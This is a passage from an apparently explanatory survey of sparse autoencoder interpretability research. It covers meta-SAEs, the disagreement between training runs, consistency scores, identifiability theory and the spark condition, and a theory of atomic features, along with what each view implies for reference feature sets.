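To break such latents into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the dictionary vectors of another SAE. They used the 49,152 vectors of one GPT-2 SAE and a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active per vector. The meta-SAE represented the latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. To check the meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions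 of those active on a given latent and asked to pick that latent's own description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Larger SAEs capture features that smaller ones miss, but they also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. They probably combine them because the sparsity penalty is lower with one latent for "blue square" than with one for "blue" and another for "square". Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of SAE gives a complete dictionary of atomic units.

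The evidence that latents are not atomic is suggestive but not decisive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so the listed parts do not fully account for the Einstein latent. A network could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany because later layers process the three similarly. Decomposing a direction into parts therefore does not prove that the network uses those parts separately. The study covered only two language models and none of the very large SAEs.

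### Training the same SAE twice

A simpler test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting values. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the vectors that detect latents and once for the dictionary vectors. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

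Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 in a test where guessing would score 0.50. The latent paired with it in the other run responds to fragments of longer words, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Any single run therefore misses some latents that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a universal list of what the model uses.

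They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss, which weakens that conclusion somewhat because the loss is part of how SAEs are trained, not part of the network. Plascencia's SAEs failed to recover the true features of synthetic data, even though exactly one list was correct. Disagreement between runs shows that a single run cannot be trusted to find the correct list, but such a list might still exist.

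Some of the disagreement may also be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports on 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialization. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their firing less often. The unstable latents from different runs also lay largely in the same subspace, but pointed in different directions within it. In a synthetic version, where the true features were confined to a few dimensions, the SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual features in it.

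### Agreement between runs is not correctness

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose reporting agreement between runs as a standard score. They compute the MCC with a second run's dictionary in place of the true one. If the latents are stable, researchers can reuse explanations of them and replicate one another's findings.

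On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached an agreement of 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, because 0.80 is an average cosine and 42% is the share of latents in common. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents and a different part of the model, compared only dictionary vectors, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Agreement rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. The studies do conflict on how TopK compares with other types of SAE. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty.

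Two runs can agree and both be wrong. If two equally strong features at right angles always occur together, every run may learn a single latent that merges them, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Agreement on that latent is then 1, but its cosine with each true feature is only 0.71. Similarly, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, normally gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data, but those directions need not be features.

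Runs can also disagree after finding the truth, as Song and colleagues showed with TopK SAEs on synthetic data:

| True features | Latents | MCC with the true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, the SAE has 80 more latents than features. Several latents can therefore match one feature equally well, and different runs settle on different ones. The gap is also wider because MCC with the truth averages over the best 80 pairs, while agreement averages over all 160 latents.

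Song and colleagues treat agreement as a practical lower bound on correctness, which fits all three rows. The merged latent is an exception, however, and their synthetic features did not include pairs that always occur together. A high agreement score therefore rules out errors that vary from run to run, but not those that the training objective encourages.

### When data alone can settle the answer

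Whether better methods could remove those errors depends on *identifiability*. A set of features is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from trivial details such as the features' order.

The best-known negative result comes from research on *disentanglement*, which tries to learn, without labels, a representation whose entries each follow one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take two independent factors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and mix them:

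$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors are also independent standard Gaussians, and some process based on them would produce exactly the same pictures. A method that uses only the pictures therefore cannot identify which pair actually produced them. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, which always has infinitely many alternatives in which every new factor depends on every old one.

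Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well. They conclude that success requires assumptions about both the data and the model, not that the task is hopeless in practice.

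SAEs assume sparsity. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are usually zero and seldom active together, nearly all the data lie on two lines, one for each factor. Describing almost any point with the mixed factors would require both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so sparsity favours the original pair.

The exact condition uses the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. If at most *s* features are active at once and the spark is greater than 2*s*, no activation has two different descriptions. The reason is short. Let **D** be the matrix of dictionary vectors, and suppose that two sets of strengths, **z** and **z**′, gave the same activation. Then

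$$\mathbf{D}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}') = \mathbf{0}$$

and **z** − **z**′ has at most 2*s* nonzero entries. That would make 2*s* or fewer of the vectors linearly dependent, which the condition forbids.

Three vectors in a plane show how uniqueness can fail. Let **a** and **b** be at right angles and let **c** = (**a** + **b**)/√2. The spark is 3, so every description is unique when only one feature is active at a time. When two can be active, the activation **a** + **b** can also be described as √2 **c**. Two SAEs could therefore have the same dictionary and still disagree about which latents fire on this input. Nelson and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, and so require agreement on the firing strengths as well as on the dictionary. Such disagreement can change coverage and every other F1 score, because these scores depend on when latents fire.

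The spark condition makes the strengths unique once the dictionary is known. To pin down the dictionary too, the data must contain enough different combinations of features. One theorem that Song and colleagues cite guarantees this with

$$n = k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen examples, where *d* is the size of the dictionary and *k* the number of active features. For 16 features with 3 active, *n* is 940,800. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, it is more than 10³⁶⁰. The theorem gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. The SAEs in the first row of the table reached 0.97 with 50,000 examples. But the guarantee offers no practical assurance about a language model.

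*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover every feature, but the proof applies in the limit where almost no input has more than one active feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a guarantee for the case where the number of features is unknown, but it identifies the smallest set of features that fits, which may not be the set the network uses.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) brings results like these under one scheme. It treats concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations. A researcher states two kinds of assumption, one about how the concepts are distributed and one about how they mix to form an activation. Under some technical conditions, one set of concepts can be replaced with another only if both kinds of assumption allow it, so the concepts are identifiable if the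 only replacements that both allow are trivial.

In the example of the two Gaussian factors, assuming only that mixing is linear allows any invertible linear change to the factors. If the factors must also be independent with equal variance, only rotations remain, but these still prevent us from identifying the real pair. Requiring at most one factor to be Gaussian rules out the rotations. For sparse dictionaries, linear mixing with a spark above 2*s* leaves only changes of order and scale.

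Ordinary SAEs do not enforce the spark condition, so this guarantee does not apply to them. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the dictionary after training. Computing the spark exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) also notes, but faster calculations give a lower bound. Passing the check would show that the dictionary is unique among models that satisfy the assumptions. If the network represents some things on circles, or if the SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, the true description may lie outside that class. Squires and Ravikumar list this as an open problem. Even within the class, uniqueness applies only to the best description of the activations, and the network's later layers might still use different units.

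### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make a similar assumption and ask what we would observe if it were true. They assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed set of *M*, and that these directions, which they call *atoms*, are distinct enough for their strengths to be recovered.

Their first theorem states that no exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than *K* units. It also states that any exact dictionary with fewer than *M* vectors needs at least 2*K* units for some inputs. A dictionary with exactly *M* vectors and at most *K* active units must be the atomic one. Earlier theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

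This seems to conflict with the "blue square" latents of Leask and colleagues, which use one unit where separate latents use two. The apparent conflict comes from how the strengths vary. If "blue" and "square" always have strength 1, one combined latent describes every blue square exactly. But if their strengths vary independently, the combined latent fits only inputs where the two strengths have one particular ratio, and no finite number of such latents covers the rest. The theorem assumes that strengths vary independently and that every combination of *K* atoms occurs. Real text can hardly contain every combination, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

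Their second theorem, the *recovery principle*, concerns dictionaries that are too small. With the right sparsity and suitably varied data, a dictionary of *m* vectors whose error is close to the minimum recovers every atom whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the *m*-th most common. This guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the *i*-th atom is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of *m*, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 vectors. In the researchers' simulations, the dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

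Three predictions follow. Many latents of a small SAE should persist in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features common in both datasets, and large enough SAEs should recover general and specific features together. To test these predictions, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

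To test the first prediction, they checked whether each latent's direction in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger sizes. On the two models, 72.6% and 69.4% of the directions had a match in all five. Comparing latents by when they fired instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

For the second, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For PCA, the overlap was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

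The third prediction is the most distinctive, because it implies that a general latent lost through splitting should eventually return. The researchers scored latents against nested labels for letter prefixes, places and species, and the two largest SAE sizes had the highest average F1 at every level. For words beginning with "a", the general latent was lost and then returned, as predicted. In the smallest SAE, one latent covered 88–100% of the words in each of four groups, such as those beginning with "ab" or "ap". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" covered only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words, because these now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, one latent again covered at least 93% of the words in every group.

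Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain the dip with *molecules*, latents that mix several atoms. A small dictionary has one latent for the whole family. A medium one has a latent for each child with the parent's direction mixed in, so nothing fires for the family as a whole. A large one has enough latents to represent the parent and each child separately. On this account, the combined latents that Leask and colleagues found come from allowing too few latents, or too few active at once. The dip for "a" disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, so sparsity may matter more here than size.

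The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that SAEs of different sizes divide activations in unrelated ways, but they are weaker evidence for atoms. SAEs of different sizes share a training objective, so they could also share errors that it causes, just as repeated runs can. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, since its directions depend on the overall variance of each dataset. A method that only grouped similar texts might also find many of the same directions in different collections.

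The theory is also compatible with much disagreement between dictionaries. It guarantees only the common atoms, which make up a smaller share of larger dictionaries, so the low overlap between the large SAEs of Paulo and Belrose does not refute it. The return of lost general features is a sharper test, but so far the evidence comes only from embedding models. The researchers suggest testing the activations inside a language model next.

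### What each view implies for a reference set

If there is one correct set of features, a reference list should contain only concepts that could plausibly be atoms, and researchers should test the list on the network before scoring anything against it. Requiring one latent per concept is then reasonable, provided the SAE is large enough and has enough active latents. The recovery principle also implies that missing a common concept is a worse sign than missing a rare one.

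If several descriptions are equally good, the reference features can be chosen to suit the task, and there is no need to look for a neutral list. For changing the name that GPT-2 predicts, the supervised dictionary of names and positions is a sensible standard even if other dictionaries fit the activations equally well. The score should let latents work in combination, and a good result on one task gives little reason to expect a good result on another. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying SAEs of several sizes for each task.

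If stability is the only requirement, the reference set is another run of the same SAE. This needs no labels and covers latents that nobody can name. Labelled concepts can then help describe the latents that recur. But runs can agree on a latent that merges separate features, so the method also needs testing on synthetic data in which some features nearly always occur together.

Differences between runs affect labelled scores whichever of these views is right. If "country names in Supreme Court citations" were on a reference list, one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs would probably get credit for it and the other might not, even though the method, data and network were the same. A fair comparison of two methods therefore requires several runs of each.
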